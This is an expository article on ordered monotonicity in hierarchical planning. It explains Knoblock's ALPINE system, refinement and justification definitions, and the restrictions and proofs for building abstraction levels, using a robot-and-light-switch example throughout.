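# Ordered monotonicity and the automatic generation of abstraction hierarchies in planning

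## Planning by levels of abstraction

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. A hierarchical planner first solves a simplified version of the problem that leaves out some of the facts, and then works the missing facts back in. Some of these simplifications have a property called ordered monotonicity, which means that filling in the detail never changes a fact that the simplified plan has already settled. For example, if the simplified plan turns on the lights in two rooms, the steps that the planner later adds to get from one room to the other will not turn either light on or off.

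The computer scientist Craig Knoblock formalized ordered monotonicity with Josh Tenenberg and Qiang Yang. He also built ALPINE, a program that computes simplifications with this property from a description of the available actions. The aim was to avoid wasted work. In *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, Knoblock explains that a planner working on every part of a problem at once will often solve one part, then have to discard that solution while solving another. Ordered monotonicity ensures that the parts already solved stay solved as the planner fills in the details. Similarly, someone who settles the outline of a plan and leaves the details to somebody else can accept any details that don't require changing the outline.

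Ordered monotonicity only limits what can happen to an abstract plan while the planner fills in detail. It does not guarantee that any workable detail exists, which is why Knoblock calls the property heuristic.

### States, operators and plans

Fink and Yang, in *Forbidding Preconditions and Ordered Abstraction Hierarchies*, illustrate the idea with a robot that travels between rooms and turns switches on and off. For a concrete case, suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, with a light switch in B and another in C. The robot starts in A with both switches off, and the goal is to have both on.

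A literal is a basic fact about this world or the negation of one, such as "robot in A", "switch B on" or "switch B not on". A state is a list of the basic facts that are true at one moment. Any basic fact not on the list counts as false, so the starting state contains only "robot in A". A goal is a partial description of a state. Here it covers the two switches but not the robot's final location.

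Each operator is an action with preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the literals it makes true or false.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | robot in A | robot in B; robot not in A |
| Move from B to C | robot in B | robot in C; robot not in B |
| Turn on switch B | robot in B; switch B not on | switch B on |
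| Turn on switch C | robot in C; switch C not on | switch C on |

(There are matching operators for moving back and for turning the switches off.)

In Knoblock's notation an operator has a set D of facts that it deletes and a set A of facts that it adds. Applying it to a state S gives the new state

S′ = (S \ D) ∪ A

which means: take S, remove the deleted facts, put in the added ones. Everything else carries over untouched. This is a strong assumption about the world, and ALPINE depends on it completely, because it means that the written description of an operator is enough to work out what the operator can never disturb.

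A plan is a sequence of operators. It is correct if each operator's preconditions hold in the state where the robot performs it, and it solves the problem if the goal holds at the end. The obvious solution here is to move from A to B, turn on switch B, move from B to C, and turn on switch C.

### From the top level down

Each literal is assigned a number called its level, and a higher number is more abstract. (Several papers call this number "criticality".) Level 0 is the full problem. The version of the problem at level 1 keeps only the literals numbered 1 or higher, the version at level 2 only those numbered 2 or higher, and so on. This series of versions is an abstraction hierarchy.

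Fink and Yang put the switches on the upper level, level 1, and the robot's position on the lower one. The robot's position is therefore absent from level 1. The move operators have no effects there, so there is no reason to use them, and turning on switch B requires only that switch B be off. The problem becomes trivial, and the abstract plan is to turn on switch B and then switch C.

The planner then moves down to level 0, where the robot's position is included again. The first step again has the precondition "robot in B", which is false, so the planner inserts a move from A to B. The other step again has the precondition "robot in C", so the planner inserts a move from B to C. The result is the four-step plan above, with the two abstract steps still in their original order. A plan that fills in an abstract plan in this way is called a refinement of it. In a hierarchy with more levels,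 the planner would repeat this process at each level down to level 0.

People plan by levels of abstraction all the time. Fink's *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies* gives the example of boiling a cup of water. The outline is to fill the cup, put it in the microwave, and turn the microwave on. People leave out opening and closing the microwave door, although the plan fails without those steps.

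Moving between rooms has no effect on switches, so a plan for getting the robot somewhere, however long the route, cannot change anything on the upper level. This property is ordered monotonicity, and a single change to the example can remove it. Suppose that entering room C trips a sensor that turns off the light in B. The abstract plan of turning on switch B and then switch C still looks valid, but the planner can now refine it only by inserting a move that undoes the first step. Either the robot goes back and turns on switch B again, or the planner abandons the abstract plan and tries the switches in the opposite order, which works.

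Backtracking across levels means abandoning an abstract plan and returning to a higher level to find another. It takes much more computation than ordinary backtracking, in which the planner only tries a different route to room C, because the planner may have to discard all the detail it added to the old plan.

Ordered monotonicity removes one cause of this, but there are others. If the door between B and C is locked and no operator can open it, the two-step abstract plan has no refinement, and the planner can detect this only after it reaches the level that includes positions and doors. The property also guarantees nothing about the quality of the finished plan. In the original domain, without the sensor, the order "switch C, then switch B" is just as good as the reverse at level 1, but takes five steps instead of four at level 0.

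A planner can leave out a literal in two ways. ALPINE removes it from the states, preconditions and effects, which gives what Knoblock calls a reduced model. The earlier planner ABSTRIPS ignored only preconditions below a threshold and kept the rest of the problem as it was, which gives a relaxed model. In a relaxed model of the robot's world, the robot would still have a position at the upper level, and moving would still change it, but the robot could turn on a switch without being in the right room. With either method, any plan that solves the full problem also solves the simplified one, but the locked door shows that the converse is false. From here on, "abstraction" means a reduced model unless the text says otherwise.

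### Why levels can save search

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve and the planner has two choices at each step. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences, and in the worst case the planner examines all of them. Now suppose an abstract plan divides the problem into four blocks of three steps each, and the planner can solve each block independently. Each block has 2³ = 8 possible sequences, so the planner examines at most 4 × 8 = 32 sequences across the four blocks.

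Levels reduce search because the planner can solve each block without regard to the others, so the numbers of choices are added instead of multiplied. This works only if a solved block stays solved. If the choices in one block could spoil another, the planner might have to try every combination across the blocks, and 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 is 4,096 again.

This sum omits the search for the abstract plan. If that plan has four steps with two choices at each, finding it adds 16 sequences and brings the total to 48, which is still small. Using two levels slows the exponential growth of the search but doesn't prevent it. A 120-step problem would have a 40-step abstract plan, with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences.

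The cure is more levels. Take a problem of 27 steps, and let each level lengthen the plan by a factor of three. The top level has a plan of three steps, which costs 8 sequences to find. Each of those steps opens into a block of three at the next level down, for 3 × 8 = 24 sequences, and each of the resulting nine steps opens into a block of three at level 0, for another 72. The total is 104, against 134,217,728 for a planner without levels. For 81 steps the total is 320. The problem has become three times as long and the search roughly three times as large. In general, with b choices per step, blocks of k steps and a solution of length l, the cost is

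bᵏ × (1 + k + k² + … + l/k) = bᵏ × (l − 1)/(k − 1)

With b and k fixed, this grows in proportion to l, whereas the cost without levels grows as bˡ.

This is the substance of the result that Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, proved: a hierarchy can cut the search space from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. He needed several assumptions to get there:

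- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution length, so longer problems have more levels.
- From each level to the next one down, the plan lengthens by the same factor k.
- The subproblems are all the same size.
- The hierarchical planner finds a shortest solution.
- All backtracking happens inside a single subproblem, and never across subproblems or levels.

These conditions are demanding, but at least one well-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, meets them. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If the top level contains only the largest disc and each lower level adds the next smaller one, the solution takes 1 move at the top level, then 3, 7 and 15 at the levels below. Each new disc roughly doubles the plan's length, and the new moves go in one at a time around the old ones.

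Most problems do not fully satisfy these assumptions. In *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, Knoblock acknowledged that they would be difficult to guarantee in general and instead offered a monotonicity property as a heuristic for judging hierarchies. Ordered monotonicity addresses only part of the last assumption. It prevents refinement from undoing the outline, but a planner may still have to return to a more abstract level because an outline has no refinement. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang later reworked the analysis with a model of search effort that they considered more accurate.

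The comparison also overstates the benefit of abstraction levels by assuming that a planner without them searches the whole space, which real planners rarely do. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (1990), Knoblock measured the benefit under two kinds of search. Abstraction reduced search exponentially with breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before any longer one and so covers the whole space. The reduction was smaller with depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails, and it depended on how much backtracking the problem required. Abstraction can't reduce search much if the planner would have found a solution quickly without it.

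Several planners can also work on independent subproblems at once. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit the linear result to Knoblock and Richard Korf, and show that many agents working concurrently can reduce the complexity further, from linear to logarithmic. The logarithm makes sense under the assumptions above, because if agents solve all the blocks of one level at the same time, the time they need depends on the number of levels, which is logarithmic in the length of the plan.

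### From GPS to ALPINE

The idea of ignoring some literals at first is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Fink traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), which could plan with a hierarchy but needed a human expert to decide which literals were important.

Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, took the next step with ABSTRIPS, a modification of the planner STRIPS. A person first had to supply a rough ordering of the predicates, the types of fact in the domain, by importance, although Sacerdoti presented ABSTRIPS as able to define a hierarchy from the STRIPS description of a problem domain. ABSTRIPS then adjusted the ordering. It gave the highest rank to preconditions that no operator could change. For each of the others, it checked whether a short plan could achieve the precondition once the more important ones held. If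 so, the precondition was a detail and kept its rank from the human ordering. If not, it moved up. Because ABSTRIPS needed the initial ordering, both Knoblock and Fink count it as only partly automatic.

ABSTRIPS also assumed that satisfying a lower-ranked goal "will never undo a higher-criticality goal", in the words of UT Austin's *Criticality Number*, a page of course notes on Sacerdoti's method. The procedure did not check this assumption. It treated a door as a detail if a short plan could open it, even if that plan disturbed something more important along the way.

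In most of the hierarchical planners that followed, the designer of the domain still built the levels by hand, a process Knoblock describes as "largely a black art". Such a planner also usually had one fixed hierarchy for every problem in its domain, which is a limitation because what counts as a detail depends on the problem. For a robot carrying boxes between rooms, doors are a detail, because the robot can open them as it goes. But if its job is to close a particular door, the door is no longer a detail, because the robot may have to plan a whole route to reach it.

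ALPINE does not need a human to supply the ordering. The first version, described in *Learning Hierarchies of Abstraction Spaces* (Knoblock, 1989), started from the operators and a set of example problems. The later version needs only the definition of the problem at hand and computes a separate hierarchy for each problem. It also replaces the unchecked assumption in ABSTRIPS with constraints derived from the operators, and any hierarchy that satisfies those constraints has ordered monotonicity.

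## What ordered monotonicity guarantees

Ordered monotonicity concerns every way of refining, or filling in, an abstract plan, so its meaning depends on what counts as a refinement. Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991), in *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning*, defined how a plan at one level relates to its refinement at the next. Knoblock later set out the property in six definitions, each building on the previous ones. The robot with its three rooms and two light switches can illustrate all six.

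### Steps that serve the goal

Let Π be a correct plan and let α and β be steps in it. P(α) is the set of α's preconditions, E(α) is the set of its effects, and α ≺ β means that α comes before β. Then α establishes a literal p for β if and only if

p ∈ E(α) ∩ P(β), α ≺ β, and no step α′ with α ≺ α′ ≺ β has p ∈ E(α′)

In words, β needs p, and α is the last step before β that makes p true. In the plan "move from A to B, turn on switch B, move from B to C, turn on switch C", the first move establishes "robot in B" for both turning on switch B and moving to C. The definition doesn't need a separate condition that no step between α and β undoes p. If one did, another step would have to restore p before β, and that step, not α, would establish p for β.

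No step establishes "switch B not on", because the switch is off from the start. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, adopt the convention that every plan has an opening step whose effects are the initial state and a closing step whose preconditions are the goal. Every precondition then has a step that establishes it, and goals become preconditions too.

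The definition of justification picks out the steps that a plan needs. A step α is justified with respect to a goal G if it has an effect u that meets either of these conditions:

- u ∈ G, and no later step has u among its effects
- α establishes u for some step β that is itself justified

A plan is justified when all its steps are. In the example, turning on switch C achieves part of the goal, and the move from B to C establishes "robot in C", which is a precondition for turning on the switch, so both steps are justified. The other two steps are justified for the same reasons. If the robot moved back to B at the end, that fifth step would be unjustified, because "robot in B" is not a goal or a precondition of any later step.

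Deleting the unjustified steps from a plan leaves one that still reaches the goal. This gives a way to turn a detailed plan into an abstract one. If we remove every literal about the robot's position from the four-step plan, the two moves no longer have any effects, so they are no longer justified. Deleting them leaves the abstract plan of turning on switch B and then switch C.

Justification is a weak test, because a justified step can still be unnecessary. Suppose the robot goes from A to B, back to A, and to B again before it touches the switch. Each move establishes the starting position for the next step, so all three count as justified. Fink defined stronger notions of justification that detect some of these loops, and gives the example of filling a cup, emptying it, and refilling it before putting it in the microwave.

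### What counts as a refinement

Write Mᵢ for the operation of deleting every literal below level i, whether from a state, a step or a whole problem. Let ρ be a problem and Πᵢ a plan that solves Mᵢ(ρ). A plan Πᵢ₋₁ is a refinement of Πᵢ if and only if:

- Πᵢ₋₁ solves Mᵢ₋₁(ρ).
- There is a one-to-one function c that takes each step α of Πᵢ to a step c(α) of Πᵢ₋₁, with Mᵢ(c(α)) = α.
- If α ≺ β in Πᵢ, then c(α) ≺ c(β) in Πᵢ₋₁.
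- Every other step of Πᵢ₋₁ is justified with respect to some literal p, where p has level i − 1 and is a precondition of c(β) for some step β of Πᵢ.

So the more detailed plan must work and contain all the abstract steps in their original order, with their missing literals restored. Any added step must be there because one of the abstract steps needs a literal that was just restored. We can call this last requirement the purpose condition.

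In the robot example, c maps the abstract step "turn on switch B" to the full version of that step, which also requires the robot to be in B. The two moves are additional steps, and each helps satisfy a precondition about the robot's position, so the four-step plan is a refinement.

Read literally, the purpose condition does not allow for goals at the lower level. If the robot must finish in A, its walk back to A serves none of the original steps. The closing step that Bacchus and Yang add solves this, because "robot in A" then reappears as a precondition of that step. They write that new steps are there "solely to achieve these new preconditions or lower level goal conditions".

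It is easy to read past the purpose condition, but the guarantee depends on it. Consider this plan:

move from A to B; turn on switch B; turn off switch B; turn on switch B; move from B to C; turn on switch C

This plan reaches the goal and keeps the two abstract steps in order, but it changes a fact that the abstract plan had established. It is not a refinement, because the only conditions that reappeared concern the robot's position, and flicking the switch does not help achieve them. Ordered monotonicity therefore guarantees nothing about a planner that adds steps like these.

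Fink mentions the purpose of new steps in his prose but leaves it out of his formal definition of a refinement. Every step of the flickering plan is justified, since turning the switch off establishes "switch B not on" for turning it on again. Without the purpose condition, the plan would therefore count as a refinement, and the robot's sensible hierarchy would fail the test for ordered monotonicity. The guarantee holds only if the planner adds steps solely to meet needs that the abstract plan left open.

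### Leaving the upper level alone

The purpose condition restricts the reason for adding a step, but it doesn't restrict what else the step does. A move that brings the robot to the right room might also change something at the upper level. An ordered refinement is a refinement in which this never happens:

for every step γ of Πᵢ₋₁, if γ adds or deletes a literal of level i or higher, then γ = c(α) for some step α of Πᵢ

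Only the original steps may change anything at level i or above. The four-step plan meets this condition because the two moves change only the robot's position.

A refinement can break this rule in two ways. One is through a side effect, as with the sensor that turns off the light in B whenever the robot enters C. Suppose the abstract plan is to turn on switch C and then switch B. In one refinement, the robot goes through B to C, turns on switch C, comes back and turns on switch B. This refinement works, but it is not ordered, because the inserted move into C has "switch B not on" among its effects, and that literal belongs to level 1. The effect is harmless here, since switch B was already off, but it still violates the definition.

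The other way is through a precondition. Suppose there is no sensor, but the robot can find the door to C only if the light in B is on. The goal is to have switch C on, so the abstract plan has one step. To refine it, the planner inserts a move from B to C, and before that move it has to insert "turn on switch B". That step changes a switch, even though no operator has a side effect and every inserted step helps get the robot into C. Knoblock's account of refinement allows for both cases: a step inserted for a low-level literal may have preconditions at higher levels, and it may undo conditions there.

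The definition of the property itself can now be short. A hierarchy is ordered monotonic if and only if

for every problem ρ, every level i > 0 and every justified plan Πᵢ that solves Mᵢ(ρ), every refinement of Πᵢ at level i − 1 is an ordered refinement

The robot's original world meets this definition. By the purpose condition, a planner may insert a step only if it contributes to a literal about the robot's position. Only moves change the robot's position, and a move requires only that the robot be at another position, so every inserted step is a move and does not change the switches.

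### Why "every" matters

Ordered monotonicity guarantees that no step added while refining an abstract plan will disturb that plan. This is stronger than having a planner check each new step and reject the ones that would disturb the plan. Knoblock describes the absence of interaction between levels as "an inherent property of a problem space". It follows from the operators and the assignment of levels, so it holds for a planner that picks its refinements at random as well as for one that checks each step.

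Replacing the last two uses of "every" with "some" gives a much weaker condition. It is close to what Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, call the monotonic property, which they proved for their planner AbTweak. This property guarantees that if a problem is solvable, at least one abstract plan can be filled in without being disturbed, however the levels are assigned. Because every hierarchy has the property, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

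As Bacchus and Yang point out, the formal definition protects every higher-level literal, including those that play no part in the abstract plan. Knoblock's informal statement refers to the literals "established in the abstract space", which could be read as protecting only the facts the plan relies on. In the world with the sensor, a plan to turn on switch C alone doesn't satisfy the formal definition, because the robot has to trip the sensor on its way in and this affects the light in B, even if that light is irrelevant to the plan.

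Changing the levels can restore the property. If switch B moves down to level 0 with the robot's position, only switch C remains on level 1, and no move affects it, so the hierarchy is ordered monotonic again. But the planner now has to work out the route and the state of switch B together.

Under ordered monotonicity, the steps inserted when refining a level i plan don't change any literal at level i or above, so that plan already contains every change to those literals, in the order they will occur. In the robot's two-step plan, both switches start off, then B is turned on, then A. However many steps refinement adds, none of them changes a switch. This protection accumulates across levels, because refining from level 3 to level 2 adds no changes to literals at level 3 or above, and neither does any later refinement.

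Demanding this for every problem in a domain is restrictive, so Knoblock also defines a version for a single problem. A hierarchy is ordered monotonic relative to a problem ρ if and only if

for every level i > 0 and every justified plan Πᵢ that solves Mᵢ(ρ), every refinement of Πᵢ at level i − 1 is an ordered refinement

The only change is that ρ is now fixed. Suppose that room A contains a fire alarm, that testing it turns off all the lights, and that "alarm tested" is on level 0. If the goal is to have both switches on, no refinement inserts an alarm test, because testing the alarm doesn't help the robot reach a switch. The hierarchy is therefore ordered monotonic relative to this problem. If the goal is to have switch B on and the alarm tested, the planner must insert a test while working at level 0, and the test changes literals on level 1. So the hierarchy is not ordered monotonic for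 the domain as a whole.

Fink prefers the term "goal-specific" because only the goal affects how the hierarchy changes from one problem to the next. Under either name, the definition still covers every justified abstract plan for the problem and every refinement of each, so the planner needs no extra precautions.

Checking refinements one at a time cannot verify ordered monotonicity, because even this small problem has infinitely many. The robot can move back and forth between two rooms any number of times before turning on a switch, and every such plan counts as a refinement. The property is usable because simple conditions on the operators are enough to guarantee it.

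### A door closed too soon

Knoblock gives an example of a violation from his comparison of ALPINE with ABSTRIPS. A robot moves boxes among seven rooms. The goal is to have box a in room 1, box b in room 6, the robot in room 3, and two of the doors closed, including door 12, between rooms 1 and 2. The steps are hard to order because the robot can close a door for good only after the boxes are in place, and it must be on the correct side when it does so.

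In this domain, ABSTRIPS puts preconditions about room location one level above the door preconditions that a short plan can achieve. Because it drops only preconditions, all the goals are present from the start, including closing door 12. But nothing at the abstract level requires a door to be open before the robot goes through it. In the resulting plan, the robot takes box a into room 1, closes door 12 behind it, and then leaves through the closed door.

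One level down, "door 12 open" reappears as a precondition of leaving. To satisfy it, the planner inserts a step that opens the door just before the robot walks out. But this step undoes "door 12 closed", a goal that the abstract plan had already achieved. The planner must then either backtrack or add another step, which would have the robot close the door, open it, go through and close it again.

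A better abstract plan was available, in which the robot leaves room 1 first and closes the door from the other side. But closed doors don't block the robot at the abstract level, so the planner had no reason to prefer the order that works. Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, traces such failures to the method's unchecked assumption that details are independent.

ALPINE builds a different hierarchy for this problem. The top level contains the locations of the boxes and the facts that cannot change. The robot's location and the state of the doors are together at the next level down, because the robot may have to get to a particular room to open or close a door. The lowest level adds facts about which things are next to each other. A planner that uses this hierarchy can still make the mistake of closing door 12 from the wrong side, but it detects the problem as soon as it tries to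 move the robot out, because the robot's location and the state of the doors are at the same level. It can then correct the mistake at that level without discarding the abstract plan for the boxes.

### Plans with no refinement

Ordered monotonicity is a condition on every refinement of an abstract plan, so a plan with no refinements satisfies it trivially. This is why the locked door between B and C did not violate it. An abstract plan can also have no refinements when the problem does have a solution.

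A switch in room B and a switch in room D each turn on a hall lamp. The robot can walk to B but cannot enter D, which has no door. A hierarchy puts "lamp on" on level 1 and the robot's position on level 0. Using the switch in B and using the switch in D are both one-step abstract plans, and they look equally good at level 1. The hierarchy is ordered monotonic because the planner inserts only moves, and no move affects the lamp. Yet the plan that uses the switch in D has no refinement, because the robot cannot reach that switch.

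What this hierarchy lacks is the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang defined. A hierarchy has it if and only if

for every solvable problem ρ, every level i > 0 and every justified plan Πᵢ that solves Mᵢ(ρ), there is a refinement of Πᵢ at level i − 1

(Their definition uses a slightly stronger notion of justification. It also requires a refinement from which one can recover the abstract plan by dropping the low-level literals and then the steps that have become redundant.) The lamp problem is solvable, since the robot can use the switch in B, so the dead end in D violates the property.

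The guarantee holds only if the problem is solvable. Tenenberg had earlier identified a more demanding property, the downward solution property, under which the full problem has a solution whenever an abstract plan exists. Knoblock notes that this is difficult to guarantee for any hierarchy that abstracts by leaving out information, because operators then apply in situations where they would not apply in the full problem.

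Knoblock calls ordered monotonicity "orthogonal" to both properties, and Bacchus and Yang use the same word for its relation to downward refinement. The lamp example shows that a hierarchy can be ordered monotonic without having downward refinement. A hierarchy can also have downward refinement without being ordered monotonic. If the world with the sensor had a second door between B and C, one without a sensor, every abstract plan would have a refinement that leaves the switches unchanged, because the robot could always use the new door. But some refinements would still use the old door and trip the sensor, so the hierarchy would not be ordered monotonic.

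Ordered monotonicity limits what refinements can do, and the downward refinement property ensures that a refinement exists. Ideally a hierarchy has both, but it can easily have only ordered monotonicity, as Bacchus and Yang's test domain shows. In this domain, a robot moves boxes between rooms. Each pair of adjacent rooms has two doors, and some doors will not open. ALPINE puts the locations of the boxes above the state of the doors, which is safe because opening a door never moves a box. But an abstract plan may send a box through a stuck door, and that plan cannot be refined even when the door beside it would have worked.

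Knoblock claims that if a problem has a solution, then some abstract plan has a refinement that leaves the abstract plan intact. We can construct such an abstract plan from a justified solution to the full problem by dropping the low-level literals and deleting the steps that no longer serve any purpose. The solution is then a refinement of the resulting plan. But the planner doesn't have the solution yet, so it can't tell which abstract plan that is.

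Both guarantees can hold at once, at least in special cases. Knoblock points to Richard Korf's work on problems that a planner can solve one goal at a time. Korf called a problem space serially decomposable if its state variables can be ordered so that each operator's effect on a variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it. In such a space, a set of ready-made operator sequences lets a planner achieve the goals in turn without having to give one up. The equivalent property for an abstraction hierarchy would ensure that the planner can always continue to the next level down and never disturbs what it has finished.

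### Long plans and slow searches

An ordered refinement can be needlessly long, as the pacing robot shows. Ordered monotonicity does remove one source of unnecessary length, the steps a planner would otherwise need to repair the outline. Bacchus and Yang make this point about the size of subproblems. If a low-level step can undo a higher-level condition, the planner may have to add steps to restore it, and a subproblem that should have been short grows.

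Ordered monotonicity also doesn't guarantee faster search. ALPINE considers whether the planner can postpone a condition without later interfering with what it has already solved, but not how difficult that condition will be to achieve. Knoblock acknowledges that if too many abstract plans have no refinement, planning may take more effort with the hierarchy than without it, but he adds that such hierarchies are easy to detect by trying them out.

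Even when every abstract plan has a refinement, the hierarchy may save little search. If the robot had to cross a maze of several hundred rooms instead of three, the two-step plan for the switches would be as easy to find as before, but finding the route would still take nearly all the work. In the extreme case, every literal is on level 0. This hierarchy saves no search, yet it is ordered monotonic because the definition restricts only levels above 0.

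## How the levels are computed from the operators

To put literals on several levels safely, Knoblock uses the operators to determine which literals a planner might change while working on others. If an operator that achieves one literal also changes a second, or needs the second to hold first, this limits where the two can go in the hierarchy. He states these limits as two restrictions. One guarantees ordered monotonicity for every problem in a domain, and a looser one guarantees it for a single problem. A short algorithm then finds levels that satisfy them.

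### The restriction for a whole domain

Write Level(x) for the level of a literal x. Restriction 1 says that for every operator α, every precondition p in P(α), and all effects e and e′ in E(α):

- Level(e) = Level(e′)
- Level(e) ≥ Level(p)

All the effects of an operator are on the same level, and none of its preconditions is on a higher one. We can call these the effects rule and the precondition rule.

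Fink and Yang explain that when the planner inserts a step to achieve a literal, the effects rule ensures that the step changes nothing on any other level. The planner may have to insert more steps to achieve that step's preconditions, and the precondition rule ensures that these further steps don't change anything on a higher level either.

In the robot's original world, a move changes two facts about the robot's position, so the effects rule puts positions A, B and C on one level. Turning on a switch requires the robot to be in the right room, so under the precondition rule the switches can't be lower than the robot's position. No rule requires the position to be as high as the switches, so the switches can have a level to themselves. No operator links the two switches, so they could also be on different levels.

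The restriction also covers both ways a refinement can disturb the upper level. With the sensor in room C, a move affects switch B, so the effects rule forces switch B onto the same level as the robot's position. If the robot instead needs the light in B to find the door to C, "switch B on" is a precondition of a move. Under the precondition rule, switch B then can't be above the robot's position. It already couldn't be below it, so the two must again share a level.

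A literal and its negation always have the same level, because an operator can't change one without changing the other. Knoblock credits David Smith and Mark Peot with pointing out that treating them separately would sometimes give slightly finer levels.

The precondition rule can also ignore any precondition that no operator can achieve, and Fink and Yang state it with this exception. If nothing can change whether two rooms are connected, the planner will never insert a step to connect them, so this fact can go at the top of the hierarchy without any danger. (Some other constraints turn out to be unnecessary too, so Restriction 1 is sufficient for ordered monotonicity but not necessary.)

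### Why the restriction is enough

Knoblock's Theorem 1 says that every hierarchy satisfying Restriction 1 is ordered monotonic. Most of the work is in a lemma:

If a hierarchy satisfies Restriction 1, then no step of a justified plan for achieving a literal l changes any literal above Level(l).

The proof represents such a plan as a graph with l at the root. An arrow runs to l from the step that finally makes l true, and from each step to every later step for which it establishes a precondition. Because the plan is justified, every step contributes to l, so a path of arrows leads from each step to l. The arrows run from earlier steps to later ones, so the graph has no loops. The depth of a step is the smallest number of arrows between it and l.

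For example, let l be "robot in C" and let the plan be to move from A to B and then from B to C. The second move has depth 1 because it makes l true. The first move has depth 2 because it establishes "robot in B", a precondition of the second move.

We prove the lemma by induction on the depth of the steps, starting at depth 1.

A step at depth 1 has l among its effects. By the effects rule, its other effects have the same level as l, so none of them is above Level(l).

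*From depth d to depth d + 1.* Let α be a step at depth d + 1. Then α establishes some precondition p for a step β at depth d, and we can compare levels as follows:

- Every effect of α has the same level as p, because p is itself an effect of α (the effects rule).
- p is no higher than the effects of β, because p is a precondition of β (the precondition rule).
- The effects of β are no higher than l, because we assumed that the lemma holds at depth d.

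Putting these together, for every effect e of α and every effect f of β,

Level(e) = Level(p) ≤ Level(f) ≤ Level(l)

so α doesn't change anything above Level(l) either. This completes the induction. In other words, as we trace a plan backwards from the literal it achieves, the levels of the effects can stay the same or fall, but they can never rise.

The proof of the theorem is by contradiction. Suppose that a hierarchy satisfies Restriction 1 but is not ordered monotonic. Then some justified abstract plan at level i has a refinement at level i − 1 in which an inserted step γ changes a literal of level i or higher. By the purpose condition, γ contributes to some literal p of level i − 1 that one of the abstract steps needs. The steps from γ to p form a chain like those in the lemma, so none of them, including γ, changes a literal above level i − 1. This contradicts the assumption about γ,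 so no such refinement exists.

We use the purpose condition only once in the proof, to show that p is on level i − 1. Without this condition, γ could be serving a literal on a higher level, and the lemma would then allow γ to change other literals on that level, as in the plan that turns switch B off and on again.

By the precondition rule, the preconditions of an inserted step γ are no higher than its effects, so they are at level i − 1 or below. Inserting a step therefore never creates new work for the planner at a higher level.

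Because the proof applies to any plan, checking two rules for each operator is enough to cover every refinement at once.

### The restriction for a single goal

Restriction 1 has to work for every goal that anybody might set in the domain, so it often links literals that have nothing to do with the problem at hand. Knoblock's Restriction 2 leaves out many of these links. It depends on which effects are relevant to the goal. Given a goal G, an effect e of an operator α is relevant if and only if at least one of these holds:

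- e is part of G
- e is a precondition of some operator that itself has a relevant effect

Relevance is defined recursively, starting from the goal. The goal literals are relevant wherever they appear as effects. The preconditions of the operators that achieve them are also relevant, as are the preconditions of the operators that achieve those, and so on until there are no new literals to add.

Restriction 2 then says that for every operator α, every relevant effect e of α, every effect e′ of α and every precondition p of α:

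- Level(e) ≥ Level(e′)
- Level(e) ≥ Level(p)

Unlike in Restriction 1, an operator with no relevant effects imposes no constraints. If an operator does have a relevant effect, its irrelevant effects can go on a lower level than the relevant one instead of having to share its level.

To see how much this can matter, take the world with the sensor and add some odd wiring, so that switch B can be turned on only while switch C is on. Restriction 1 now gives three constraints:

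- The robot's position and switch B share a level, because entering C changes both.
- Switch C is no lower than the robot's position, because the robot has to be in C to use it.
- Switch B is no lower than switch C, because turning on B requires C to be on.

The only way to satisfy all three is to put everything on one level, so the hierarchy collapses.

Now suppose the goal is only to have switch C on. The relevant effects concern switch C and the robot's position. Switch B isn't in the goal, and no operator that could help with the goal has it as a precondition, so the operator that turns on switch B imposes no constraints and the wiring no longer matters. Entering C still affects switch B, but this only means switch B can't be above the robot's position. This allows three levels, with switch C at the top, the robot's position in the middle and switch B at the bottom. The result is sensible,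 since the plan doesn't depend on the light in B.

If the goal is to have switch B on, all three constraints apply again and there is only one level. This makes sense because the robot has to go to C, turn on the switch there and come back before it can turn on switch B, so the planner can't plan the switch settings without also planning the route. Knoblock reports that the constraints for a particular problem often produce a useful hierarchy even when those for the whole domain produce a single level.

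Theorem 2 says that every hierarchy satisfying Restriction 2 for a given problem is ordered monotonic relative to that problem. The proof is nearly the same, because the lemma never really needed the effects of an operator to be on *equal* levels. It only needed the effect that the plan makes use of to be at least as high as the operator's other effects. At depth 1 the effect in use is l, and for a step α further back it is p, the precondition that α establishes. So the comparison becomes

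Level(e) ≤ Level(p) ≤ Level(q) ≤ Level(l)

where e is any effect of α and q is the effect for which the plan uses β.

We also have to check that these effects are relevant, since Restriction 2 applies only to relevant effects. Each step of a justified abstract plan contributes to the goal, so it has a relevant effect, which makes its preconditions relevant. The same reasoning applies to the steps that achieve those preconditions, and so on back through the plan.

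This also explains why Restriction 1 requires equality. If we don't know the goal, any effect of an operator might be the one a plan uses. Each effect must then be at least as high as all the others, so they must all be on the same level.

### From constraints to levels

In four steps, Knoblock's algorithm collects the constraints in a directed graph and then sorts the graph. Each node stands for a literal and its negation. An arrow from a to b means that a cannot be at a lower level than b.

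For a whole domain, the algorithm first builds a constraint graph by going through the operators one at a time. For each operator, it picks any one effect and draws arrows in both directions between that effect and each of the others, which forces them all onto one level. It then draws an arrow from the chosen effect to each precondition. The other effects don't need their own arrows to the preconditions because they are already tied to the chosen effect.

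For a single problem, the algorithm starts from the goal instead:

- Take a goal literal that the algorithm has not dealt with yet, and mark it as dealt with.
- Find every operator that has this literal among its effects.
- For each such operator, draw arrows from the literal to all the operator's other effects and to all its preconditions.
- Do the same for each of those preconditions, since the planner may have to achieve them as well.

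The marks ensure that this process stops. Getting the robot into B may require it to be in A, and vice versa, but the algorithm deals with each literal only once.

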